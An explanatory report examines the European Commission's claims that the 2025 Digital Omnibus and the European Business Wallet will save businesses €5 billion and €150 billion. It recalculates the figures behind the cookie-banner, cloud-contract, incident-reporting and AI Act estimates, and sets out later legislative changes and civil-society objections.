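# The European Commission's claim that the Digital Omnibus will save businesses billions

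## What did the Commission say businesses would save?

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws for the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend and adopt, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the EU's rules on artificial intelligence, data, privacy and cybersecurity. It presented the changes as a way to cut paperwork. In its press release, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, the Commission said simpler rules would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It said a separate proposal, the European Business Wallet, could save them another €150 billion each year.

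### What the proposals would change

In the EU, an omnibus is a package that amends several existing laws at once. The Digital Omnibus consists of two proposals, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The Commission proposed to postpone those duties by up to 16 months so that technical standards could be ready first. It also proposed to let small mid-caps (companies with 250 to 749 employees and limited turnover or assets) use the simpler technical documentation already open to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which would reach another 8,250 companies. Firms would no longer have a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and the Commission and national governments would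 promote such knowledge instead. Parliament and the member states adopted the AI omnibus in amended form on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The data omnibus is still under negotiation. It would consolidate five EU laws into two: the Data Act, which governs access to data and switching between cloud providers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Websites would no longer need consent for harmless cookies, such as those that count visits, and visitors could refuse the rest with one click. Smaller cloud providers would not have to renegotiate older contracts to meet the switching rules. A firm hit by a cyberattack may now have to report it under several laws, but under the proposal it would report it once, through a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

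The wallet proposal would create a new tool without changing existing duties. A firm would buy a wallet from an authorised provider and use it to prove its identity, sign documents, store licences and exchange official messages with public authorities anywhere in the EU. Public bodies would have to start accepting wallets within two years of adoption, but firms would not have to use them.

### What counts as a saving

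The €5 billion refers to administrative costs, the money firms spend on supplying information and keeping records required by law. These are one part of compliance costs, which include everything a firm spends to obey a law, such as changes to products, staff training and conformity checks. For example, filling in a registration form for an AI system is an administrative cost, while redesigning the system to meet the law's requirements is a compliance cost but not an administrative one.

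Savings also differ in how often they come. A cloud provider that avoids renegotiating a contract saves once, while a website owner who no longer has to maintain a consent banner saves every year. An annual saving of €1 million adds up to €3 million over three years.

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for major proposals, which is a formal study comparing the costs and benefits of policy options. It did not prepare one for this package and relied instead on staff working documents, which are supporting analyses by its own officials. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), numbered SWD(2025) 836, contains the calculations behind the €5 billion figure and accompanies both the AI omnibus and the data omnibus. A separate analysis covers the wallets.

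### One sum, several wordings

The Commission did not describe the €5 billion consistently. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), a news article of the same day, says the measures "could" save up to that amount, while the factsheet, the European Union's *Digital Package* (2025), says they "will".

The European Commission made a more serious error in the questions and answers on its *Digital Package* page, where it called the €5 billion "one-off savings". On the same page, it listed annual savings of more than €800 million from the new cookie rules and around €20 million from narrower duties to share data with governments, alongside a one-off €1.5 billion for cloud providers. In the press release, it also counted at least €225 million a year from simpler AI Act documentation and related relief for smaller companies.

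The €5 billion is a cumulative total of annual and one-off savings. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)*, a summary of the data omnibus, splits it into at least €1 billion a year from entry into force and another €1 billion in one-off savings, for a total of "at least EUR 5 billion over 3 years by 2029". Those minimums add up to only €4 billion over three years. The wording also changes from "up to" to "at least" €5 billion, but the same number can hardly be both the most that the whole Digital Omnibus would save and the least that the data omnibus would save by itself.

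The European Commission keeps a running tally of its simplification measures, in which it counts the Digital Omnibus as saving €1.2 billion a year.

### Where the €150 billion comes from

The wallet estimate rests on a long analysis, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) numbered SWD(2025) 837. The consultancy NTT DATA led the underlying cost-benefit study. Its method was the Standard Cost Model, the EU's usual way of pricing paperwork:

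administrative cost = hourly labour cost × hours per task × times per year × number of firms

The Commission applied this formula to six kinds of task, including proving identity, exchanging documents and applying for permits. It valued labour at €33.50 an hour, took the hours per task from earlier studies and the frequency of the tasks from a survey, and scaled the result up to all 32.7 million firms and self-employed people in the EU. Its maximum estimate assumed that wallets would replace all the manual work in these tasks, so the saving in effect equals their full current cost.

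The table below shows the averages per firm. The two net rows are recalculations. The first-year figure is the yearly saving minus all costs, and the figure for later years is the yearly saving minus only the yearly cost.

| | Microenterprise (under 10 employees) | Other SME (10 to 249) | Large company (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the EU | 30.8 million | 1.8 million | 53,061 |
| Maximum yearly saving | €4,000 | €42,250 | €97,300 |
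| One-off cost | €620 | €2,600 | €180,000 |
| Yearly cost | €500 | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Net, first year | €2,880 | €34,650 | −€132,700 |
| Net, later years | €3,500 | €37,250 | €47,300 |

Only the last row appears in the leaflet for businesses, the European Union's *European Business Wallets* (2025). The omission hardly matters for small firms, but the average large company would need almost four years to recover its set-up cost (€180,000 divided by €47,300 is 3.8).

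At €33.50 an hour, the €4,000 for a microenterprise corresponds to about 119 hours a year, or roughly three working weeks, in businesses that have 1.5 workers on average. To reach the maximum estimate, they would have to eliminate all of those hours.

The European Commission calculated that if 75% of firms adopted European Business Wallets, they would save at most €154.45 billion a year before costs. The wallets would cost them €45.5 billion in the first year and about €20.4 billion in each later year, leaving a net saving of €108.95 billion in the first year and €134.02 billion in each later year. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2025) gives the saving from universal adoption as €205.82 billion before costs, with a net saving of €145.15 billion in the first year and €178.59 billion in the second.

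The Commission did not explain in its press material which of these figures "€150 billion" came from. In the questions and answers, it made the figure conditional on all companies taking up wallets, which would fit the €145.15 billion. In the press release, the condition was only "broad uptake". That sounds more like the 75% scenario, but the nearest figure for businesses in that scenario is €154.45 billion before subtracting costs. The Commission's *Business Wallets* page and NTT DATA's *European Business Wallet* both give "at least EUR 160 billion" a year.

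Whichever calculation it was, the result depends heavily on the smallest firms. Microenterprises account for about 60% of the maximum saving at 75% uptake (30.8 million × 0.75 × €4,000 is €92.5 billion). They are also the least likely to sign up. The European Commission built an index of readiness from two things, whether firms trade across EU borders and how digital they are. Large companies scored 86% and microenterprises 9%, for an overall rate of 10.43%. The 75% has no comparable measurement behind it: the Commission called it a realistic upper bound and pointed out that it matches a 2030 target set by DigitalEurope, an industry association. In consultations, SMEs said that they would be unlikely to use a wallet if they had to pay for it, and the model charges even a microenterprise €500 a year. (Sole traders could get a basic messaging service for about €45.)

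The Commission also worked out a lower estimate. It asked survey participants how far a unified digital system would cut the cost of the six kinds of task. From the 38 usable answers from businesses, it calculated an average reduction of at least 36%. This lowers the saving at 75% uptake to €55.32 billion before costs and €34.89 billion a year after costs, from the second year on. Even this may be too high, because the survey went mainly to participants in EU pilot projects on digital identity, who have an interest in the subject, and only 65 of the 340 organisations contacted replied. The Commission listed the small number of replies among the limitations of its method.

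At the lower estimate and 10.43% uptake, firms would save a net €4.85 billion a year from the second year. The Commission's own estimates therefore range from about €5 billion to well over €130 billion a year, and the press release used a figure near the top. That figure is best read as describing what paperwork costs now and what firms would save if nearly everyone adopted a tool that worked perfectly.

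### Why €155 billion is wrong

Some news reports added the two headline numbers together, including Adhimi's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* on the trade site eeNews Europe. The sum has no meaning, because €5 billion is a cumulative saving by 2029 and €150 billion is a yearly one. The two figures also belong to different laws, one of which firms could choose not to use.

Converted to yearly figures, the Commission's claimed savings are €1.2 billion for the Digital Omnibus and €150 billion for the wallets, so the Digital Omnibus would provide less than 1% of the total. The rest would come from the wallet proposal, which doesn't change any rules on AI, privacy or cookies.

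Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, made a different mistake, reporting the cumulative total as an annual one, "at least 5 billion euros a year by 2029". The article's subheading also attributes the whole €5 billion to changes in the AI Act, although the only AI saving the Commission quantified in its press release was the €225 million a year.

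### The €37.5 billion target

The Digital Omnibus is the seventh omnibus in a series. The Commission wants to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and at least 35% for SMEs by the end of 2029, which it equates to cutting recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion a year. One-off savings do not count towards that target, so the Digital Omnibus contributes only its recurring savings of €1.2 billion a year, about 3% of the total. The cuts to sustainability reporting and related duties in the first omnibus contribute €4.5 billion.

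According to the European Commission, its simplification measures since January 2025 amounted to more than €22 billion in net annual savings by 31 July 2026, plus €5.6 billion in one-off savings. Twelve omnibus packages accounted for €14 billion of the annual figure. In a June 2026 version of the same page, the Commission had reported €15 billion, with €11.9 billion from ten packages. The Commission counts a package's savings when it proposes the package, so the total includes the data omnibus, which Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on and which has so far saved firms nothing.

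If the €37.5 billion target is 25% of recurring administrative costs, those costs total €150 billion a year, the same as the Commission's figure for savings from the wallets. The two amounts may not cover the same paperwork, since the wallet analysis also includes dealings between firms and procedures under national law. Still, the Commission does not seem to count the full wallet saving towards its target. That saving alone would be four times the target, but the total counted so far is little more than €22 billion.

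## How was the €5 billion calculated?

The European Commission added up the €5 billion in Annex II of its staff working document, a table of twelve measures and the administrative costs that each would save. Ten of the measures benefit businesses. The Commission printed the total without showing the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct:

(€1,335.6 million a year × 3 years) + €1,043.9 million one-off = €5,050.8 million

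This recalculation is within €250 of the Commission's total. The three years are 2027 to 2029 because the Commission assumed the new rules would apply from early 2027.

The next table groups the ten measures by subject. The group totals and shares are recalculations. Where the Commission gave a range, they use the top figure, as the Commission did.

| | Recurring (€ million a year) | One-off (€ million) | Total by 2029 (€ million) | Share |
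|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banners | 820.0 | – | 2,460.0 | 48.7% |
| AI Act (four measures) | 429.4 | – | 1,288.2 | 25.5% |
| Cloud contracts | – | 1,016.0 | 1,016.0 | 20.1% |
| Incident reporting | 41.5 | – | 124.6 | 2.5% |
| Other data rules | 44.7 | 27.9 | 162.0 | 3.2% |
| Total | 1,335.6 | 1,043.9 | 5,050.8 | 100% |

Savings on cookie banners and cloud contracts together make up more than two thirds of the total. The most disputed changes to the GDPR, such as those on training AI with personal data, add nothing to it. The Commission left out any measure for which it lacked specific enough data, so businesses could make savings that the total does not include.

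The €5 billion does not include the €1,003.6 million that public authorities would save by 2029. About €960 million of that would come from removing cookie banners from government websites.

### Cookie banners

The largest item comes from one short multiplication:

10 million websites × 41% with a cookie banner × €400 a year × 50% no longer needing one = €820 million a year

The €400 comes from a 2014 Commission estimate that complying with the cookie rules cost an average of about €900 per website. That covered legal advice, updates to the privacy policy and technical work on the site. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission raised the €900 by 2% a year for inflation to get €1,200, then spread it over three years, the assumed lifespan of a website. But compounding 2% over the eleven years to 2025 gives about €1,120, or €373 a year, which would lower the saving to about €765 million a year.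 The Commission also counted the whole amount as an administrative cost, although technical work on a website is closer to a compliance cost.

The arithmetic slip matters much less than the doubt about the €900 itself. When the Commission asked firms what they spend, the answers were very far apart:

- Small and medium-sized firms in a consultation panel reported between €100 and €2,000 a year.
- A business association said that a medium-sized publisher spends €100,000 to €500,000 a year on maintaining its banner.
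- An e-commerce company or group put its yearly staff costs at around €2 million, though for all the rules in the ePrivacy Directive, the law that contains the cookie rule.

The Commission concluded that these answers confirmed the €400, but they show only that €400 is a possible figure for a small firm. The same formula gives a saving of €205 million a year at the low end of the small firms' range and €4.1 billion at the high end. Publishers and online shops have much higher costs, but these would not necessarily raise the true saving, because sites that use cookies for personalised advertising would still have to ask for consent.

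The assumption that half of the websites could drop their banners also has little evidence behind it. The Commission used a 2020 study by the consultancy Deloitte to estimate that 60% of cookies would no longer need consent. But a website has to show a banner if even one of its cookies needs consent, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how many websites could drop their banners. More relevantly, 40% of the small firms on the consultation panel said they used cookies mainly for website statistics, which the proposal would exempt.

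The Commission may have underestimated the saving in one respect. The 41% comes from a study older than the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission assumed that 85% of the websites people visit have a banner when it calculated how much time banners take up. Both percentages could be right, since busy websites are more likely to have banners than obscure ones. But if 85% of all websites had them, the saving would be €1.7 billion a year.

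For the public sector, the Commission assumed that there are 1 million websites, that all of them have banners, and that 80% could remove them. It did not subtract this 1 million from the 10 million, so it may have counted some websites twice.

### Cloud contracts

The Data Act's rules on switching cloud providers have applied since 12 September 2025. The Commission proposed to exempt contracts signed before that date for custom-made services, meaning software or platforms that the provider has largely adapted to one customer's needs. The saving is what providers would otherwise spend renegotiating those contracts.

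To price one renegotiation, the Commission assumed that it takes 105 hours of work by 1.25 lawyers, 1.25 IT experts and a fifth of a secretary:

105 × (1.25 × €40.50 + 1.25 × €32.70 + 0.2 × €26.30) = €10,159.80

At €10,159.80 per contract, the total for 100,000 contracts is €1,015.98 million. The amount per contract is equivalent to about 284 hours of work, or seven weeks for one person.

The number of contracts is the weakest part of the calculation. The Commission wrote that the exemption would cover "at least 100,000 contracts" and cited "stakeholder input", but did not explain who supplied the number or how they arrived at it. The estimated saving from the exemption is proportional to this number, so with 50,000 contracts the €5 billion total would fall by €500 million.

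In its press materials, the Commission gave the cloud saving as €1.5 billion instead of €1.016 billion because it included a second exemption, for software and platform services from SMEs and small mid-caps. The Commission started from about 2,600 software start-ups in France and assumed that at least 5,000 such providers across the EU have 50 older contracts each. At 30 hours of work per contract, renegotiating these simpler contracts would cost €2,353.80 each, or €588.5 million in total. In its text, the Commission rounded the two savings down to €1 billion and €500 million, which add up to €1.5 billion.

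Annex II includes only the first exemption. The Commission said it left out savings for narrower groups, such as SMEs, where those savings might overlap with a broader item. A small provider of custom-made software could qualify under both exemptions. This was a cautious choice, since including the second exemption in full would have raised the total to €5.6 billion.

About two thirds of the €1.5 billion comes from the exemption for custom-made services, which providers of any size could use. The Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu wrongly attributed the whole amount to exemptions for SMEs.

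### Incident reporting

This saving would come from the single-entry point, the proposed EU portal for reporting cyber incidents. The European Commission estimated that at least 160,000 organisations have to report under more than one law, and that each has 1.18 incidents a year, or 188,800 in total. It put the cost of a report at €440, for 12 hours of staff time, and assumed that the single-entry point would halve it:

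188,800 reports × €440 × 50% = €41.5 million a year

The 1.18 comes from a survey of more than 4,000 organisations by Cloudflare, an internet security company. The Commission treated every incident as reportable, but the main EU cybersecurity law requires firms to report only significant ones.

The Commission also calculated the savings from a count of actual reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collected 1,340 reports on its platform in 2024, and halving their cost would save €294,800 a year. The Commission presented the two results as alternatives and put the larger one, which is 141 times the smaller, in Annex II.

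It justified the larger number by pointing out that firms report too few incidents and that a simpler system would encourage them to report more. But firms would then spend more than they do now. The 1,340 reports they file now cost about €0.6 million a year. At half the cost per report, 188,800 reports would cost €41.5 million. The saving exists only in comparison with firms reporting every incident under the present rules, which they are far from doing.

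Some of the other assumptions are cautious. The €440 leaves out IT tools and outside lawyers, and small firms told the Commission that a report could cost them from €500 to €35,000. In any case, this item has little effect on the total, which would fall from €5.05 billion to €4.93 billion with the smaller figure.

### The low end and the average firm

For two of the ten measures, the Commission gave a range and used the upper figure in its total. One is the delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, at €68 million to €204 million a year. The other is cheaper access to public-sector data for small mid-caps, at €4.75 million to €19 million. To reach €19 million, all 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU would have to apply for such data once a year and have a €500 fee waived. Public bodies would lose the same amount in fees.

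Using the low end of both ranges reduces the recurring savings to €1,185.4 million a year and the total to €4.6 billion. That annual figure rounds to €1.2 billion, the amount in the Commission's running tally of its simplification measures, so the Commission may have used the low ends for that tally.

Recurring savings of €1,335.6 million a year come to an average of about €52 for each of the 25.85 million companies the EU had in 2023. The savings would be very uneven. The Commission estimates that a firm that could remove its cookie banner would save €400 a year and that many others would save nothing.

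### A start in early 2027

The AI omnibus was in force well before early 2027. The data omnibus, which accounts for €3.76 billion of the total, will not be.

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, had planned to agree on a position in June 2026. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT (2026), reported that a group of them led by Germany asked for more time. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the governments' ambassadors tried again without success on 7 October and reached agreement on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

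Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date may be optimistic, because members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

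The recurring savings from the data omnibus are €906.2 million a year (€1,335.6 million minus €429.4 million for the AI Act). Each year of delay therefore takes about €0.9 billion off the total by 2029. If the data omnibus applied from the start of 2028, the total would be €4.1 billion.

The Council also changed the proposal in ways that affect the savings, above all on cookies. The news service Agence Europe reported during the negotiations that 13 member states, including Germany and France, wanted to take the cookie rules out of the package, which would have removed almost half of the €5 billion. The rules stayed in, but in a different form.

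*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists six purposes for which websites would not need consent under the Council's text, including anonymous visitor statistics, security, and measuring advertisements that match the content of a page. The list is close to the Commission's, so the assumption that half of the websites could drop their banners is about as plausible as before. Websites would still need consent if their statistics service used the data for its own purposes.

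The Council rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser and to require websites to respect them. The rejection would not reduce the €5 billion, because the Commission had estimated the plan's benefit separately, at about €500 million a year in time saved for users.

A less conspicuous change would reduce businesses' savings far more. The Commission wanted to move the cookie rule into the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. The Council kept it in the ePrivacy Directive, which governments must first write into national law. Cornelißen reported that they would have 24 months to do so. If the data omnibus entered into force in mid-2027 and governments took the full 24 months, websites could start removing banners in mid-2029, and businesses would save €410 million by the end of that year instead of €2,460 million.

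The Council replaced the EU's single-entry point for incident reporting with one in each country. Several governments had objected that an EU portal would be complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe. Firms that operate in several countries might have to report the same incident in each of them, though those in only one could still report it once. The software industry group BSA criticised an earlier version of the Council's text for creating "fragmented and overlapping national reporting channels".

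National portals would also cancel a saving for public authorities. The Commission estimated that building portals for all member states would cost €15 million, compared with €6 million for a single EU portal, and it counted the €9 million difference as a saving.

Agence Europe named trade secrets, cookies and incident reporting as the main points of dispute, not cloud contracts. Delay is a greater threat to this saving. The duty to adapt older contracts has applied since September 2025, and a provider that has already renegotiated a contract cannot save the cost of doing so. Other contracts will have expired before an exemption takes effect. The Commission counted all 100,000 contracts, without deducting any for renegotiation or expiry.

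If the Council's version of the data omnibus entered into force at the start of 2028, and governments took the full 24 months over the cookie rule, businesses would save nothing on cookie banners by the end of 2029. They would also lose a year of the smaller recurring savings, worth €86.2 million. The total would then be about €2.5 billion if no provider had yet renegotiated its cloud contracts. If all of them had, it would be about €1.5 billion, with the AI Act accounting for almost 90% of it.

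## How much of the saving comes from changing the AI Act?

Changes to the AI Act account for up to €429.4 million a year, or €1.29 billion of the €5.05 billion the Commission expects businesses to save by 2029. Of the AI Act savings, 52% comes from ending firms' duty to make sure staff understand AI (the AI literacy duty) and 47.5% from delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the original text of the AI omnibus, gives a slightly higher range, €297.2 million to €433.2 million, because it includes about €3.7 million for public authorities.

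In its press release, the Commission said that simpler documentation and related relief for smaller companies would save €225 million a year. That figure matches the sum of two estimates, €222.75 million for the literacy duty and €2.5 million for documentation by small mid-caps. If that is where the figure comes from, 99% of it is for the literacy duty, which has nothing to do with documentation and covers firms of every size.

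The evidence behind all these figures is thin. In the staff working document, the European Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It quantified only four of its changes for businesses. Its main evidence was an estimate from 2021, when it proposed the Act, and a September 2025 survey that received 44 responses from companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements early.

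### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems include requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The easiest way for a company to comply with the AI Act is to follow harmonised standards. A product that meets these technical standards is legally presumed to meet EU law. In some cases, a company that follows them can also assess its own system instead of paying an outside body to do so. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards in May 2023, but they missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. In a public consultation, AI developers most often named the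 lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle.

The Commission therefore proposed that the rules start to apply 6 months (for sensitive uses) or 12 months (for products) after it confirms that standards or other guidance are available. They would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, a delay of at most 16 months, and no later than 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of at most 12 months.

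The estimated saving is the extra cost of complying without standards. The Commission took its 2021 estimate of what the high-risk rules would cost all companies together, which was €100 million to €500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification. It then assumed that these costs would be 34% higher without standards:

34% × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million a year

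The 34% comes from the AI Pact survey. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission did not show how it turned these answers into an average, but using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two and zero for the rest gives the same result:

(20% × 80%) + (13.33% × 65%) + (26.67% × 35%) + (40% × 0%) = 34%

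The Commission counted missing answers as zero, which lowers its estimate. If it had left out the respondents who gave no answer, the average would have been 57% and the saving €113 million to €340 million a year.

The more serious weakness is how few firms gave a figure. Respondents could choose which parts of the survey to fill in, and percentages such as 13.33% and 26.67% are possible only if 15 or 30 of the 44 answered this question. Of those, 9 or 18 gave a figure. They were predicting the cost of rules that did not yet apply to them. Almost half of the firms in the survey had more than 750 employees.

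The 2021 estimate was controversial. The Commission put the cost at no more than about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, pointed out that the estimate excluded some of the cost categories in the study it mainly relied on. The think tank CEPS (2021), which worked on that study, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, although only firms without one would pay the full amount.

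Other estimates were much larger. According to Tech Monitor, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, expected the Act to cost businesses a total of €31 billion by 2025, when the annual cost would exceed €10 billion. CEPS replied that the center's figures for small firms were too high. Since the saving from the delay is a fixed percentage of the 2021 estimate, any error in that estimate changes the saving by the same proportion.

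The Commission also counted the saving for too long. It included €204 million for each year from 2027 to 2029, or €612 million in total. But a delay can spare firms the extra cost only while it lasts. Afterwards they have to comply, with or without standards. Between 2027 and 2029, the longest possible delay covers 11 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for products, so the saving is about €204 million at most. Including the last five months of 2026 for sensitive uses would raise the maximum to €272 million.

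Some firms will have saved even less. The AI omnibus entered into force only six days before the rules for sensitive uses were due to apply, so companies that had prepared for the original date had already paid for much of the work.

On the other hand, the Commission left out a potentially larger benefit. During the delay, firms can also put off the ordinary costs of complying, which come to €200 million to €600 million a year on the 2021 figures, about three times the extra cost of having no standards. They will have to pay most of the set-up costs later, but some costs will never arise. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more of them. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.)

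These ordinary costs would not belong in the €5 billion, because they are mostly compliance costs, not administrative ones. The €204 million would not belong there either. The Commission listed it in a table of administrative costs, but calculated it from the full cost of complying with the high-risk rules, which includes work on the AI systems themselves.

### The AI literacy duty

Parliament and the Council added the literacy duty to the AI Act during negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 estimate did not cover it. It has applied since 2 February 2025 to firms that develop or use AI, however low the risk. The Commission calculated the saving from ending it as follows:

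1.65 million firms × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 = €222.75 million a year

The first two numbers come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and together give 222,750 firms. The €1,000 is the assumed yearly cost of the duty to each firm, on top of the training it would provide anyway.

The AI Pact survey suggests a higher cost. About 54% of respondents said the duty had caused them extra expense because they were unsure what it required, even though they were already training their staff. When the European Commission asked how much, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000. The percentages fit a total of 36 answers, so the last group was three firms.

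The Commission chose an average much lower than the survey answers because large companies, which have more staff to train, were overrepresented in the survey. That is a good reason to choose a lower figure, but it does not explain why the figure should be €1,000 rather than €300 or €3,000. The saving would be €67 million a year at €300 and €668 million at €3,000.

The number of firms is already out of date because it is based on the 13.5% that used AI in 2024. The share rose to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures published a few weeks after the proposal and reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). At 20%, the saving would be €330 million a year. The share was only 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, so it will probably keep rising. The Commission calculated that the saving could reach €1.24 billion if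 the EU met its target of 75% of firms using AI in 2030. The Commission also left out firms with fewer than 10 employees, although the duty covers them too.

Whatever its true size, this saving is hard to classify as a saving in administrative costs, because the duty requires firms to train people rather than to supply information to the authorities.

### Documentation and registration

The two remaining items do concern paperwork, but together they come to less than €2.7 million a year, or 0.6% of the AI total.

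The larger one comes from letting small mid-caps use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. In 2021 the Commission estimated that documentation and the provision of information would cost about €8,000. It assumed that simplification would cut this by a quarter:

1,250 companies × €8,000 × 25% = €2.5 million a year

The Commission's number of companies seems to be wrong. The Commission wrote that the EU has 38,000 small mid-caps, that 41% of companies in their size class use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10% of the developers. Multiplying these numbers gives about 520 companies, which would put the saving at €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives 1,267 companies, which is close to the Commission's figure, so the Commission apparently forgot that step.

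The same mistake affects the Commission's claim that 8,250 additional companies would benefit from simpler rules. That number appears to be the sum of the 1,250 small mid-caps and 7,000 SMEs that could use a simplified quality management system. With 520 small mid-caps, the total would be about 7,500. The Commission did not estimate how much money the 7,000 SMEs would save.

The last item concerns systems used in a sensitive area that their developers have judged not to be high-risk, for example because they only carry out preparatory tasks. The AI Act requires developers to enter these systems in a public EU database, and the Commission proposed to end that requirement. It assumed that registration takes 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per firm, and estimated that at most 1,485 firms would be affected:

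222,750 firms using AI × 1/3 that develop it × 10% with high-risk uses × 20% exempt × €100 = €148,500 a year

That is 0.03% of the AI saving. The cost of public registration to businesses is therefore negligible, and rights groups defend registration on other grounds.

### What the final law changed

The savings above are estimates for the law as the Commission proposed it, but Parliament and the Council changed three of the four measures before adopting it. The table compares those estimates with the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus as it now applies. The last column is an assessment based on the recalculations above.

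| | Commission's estimate (€ million a year) | Final law | What remains of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy duty | 222.75 | Softened | An unknown part |
| Delay to high-risk rules | 68 to 204 | Kept, with fixed dates | About one year's worth instead of three |
| Small mid-cap documentation | 2.5 | Kept | About €1 million a year, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Registration | 0.15 | Duty kept, form shortened | Almost nothing |

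The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI with sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, the latest dates possible under the proposal. Firms therefore get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. But the dates will not move if the standards are late again, in which case firms would face in 2028 the extra cost that the delay was meant to spare them.

Firms must still take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The European Parliament and Council specified that firms do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual, and they required the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. This could reduce the expense that firms in the survey blamed on uncertainty. But on the Commission's assumptions, weakening the duty can't save the full €222.75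 million, because that estimate was for removing the duty altogether.

Small mid-caps received the relief the Commission proposed, including a lower ceiling on fines. The simpler documentation will save them nothing for most of 2027, because the high-risk rules will not yet require them to produce any, but the Commission included that year in its estimate of the savings. Developers still have to register systems they consider exempt, but they have to provide two fewer items of information.

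The European Commission justified not carrying out an impact assessment partly by writing that it had no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. But it could have tested and compared fixed dates and a softer literacy duty, both of which Parliament and the Council later chose.

They also made changes that the Commission's estimate does not cover. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law instead of most of the AI Act, and the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already give enough protection for firms to skip some of the AI Act's requirements. Both changes could save manufacturers money by removing overlapping requirements.

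Another change adds costs. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if they can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards, so some companies will have to spend more on filters and monitoring.

Leaving those changes aside, the remaining savings depend mostly on the literacy duty. Businesses would save about €880 million by 2029 if the softer duty cost them nothing, and about €210 million if it cost them as much as the old one. Both figures include one year of savings from the delay, at the Commission's highest estimate, and keep its other estimates unchanged. The true amount is probably between the two, well below the €1.29 billion that the Commission included in its total.

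## Is it simplification or deregulation?

Lawmakers can make a law cheaper to obey by simplifying it, so that firms meet the same duty with less work, or by deregulating, which means removing, narrowing or postponing the duty. Letting a firm report a cyber incident once instead of three times is simplification, while no longer requiring the report would be deregulation. Both save firms money, but deregulation may leave the people the duty protects worse off.

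The Commission presents the Digital Omnibus as simplification, while many civil society groups call it deregulation. They disagree partly because the Commission looks at whether a law keeps its objectives, and its critics look at whether firms keep their duties. Delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, for example, can count as simplification because the objectives stay the same, or as deregulation because firms' duties start later.

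### The civil society objection

On 13 November 2025, before the Commission had published its proposals, 127 organisations called on it to halt them, according to *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), a statement by ENAR, an anti-racism network that joined the appeal. The final version of their joint letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), has 133 signatories, including Amnesty International, the digital rights network EDRi, the privacy organisation noyb, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory and the Austrian Trade Union Federation.

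The signatories expected "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and made three demands:

- The Commission should immediately stop any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules, the AI Act or other core digital protections.
- It should reaffirm its commitment to regulation based on rights, including strong enforcement of existing law.
- It should remain accountable and give civil society and affected communities a meaningful part in lawmaking.

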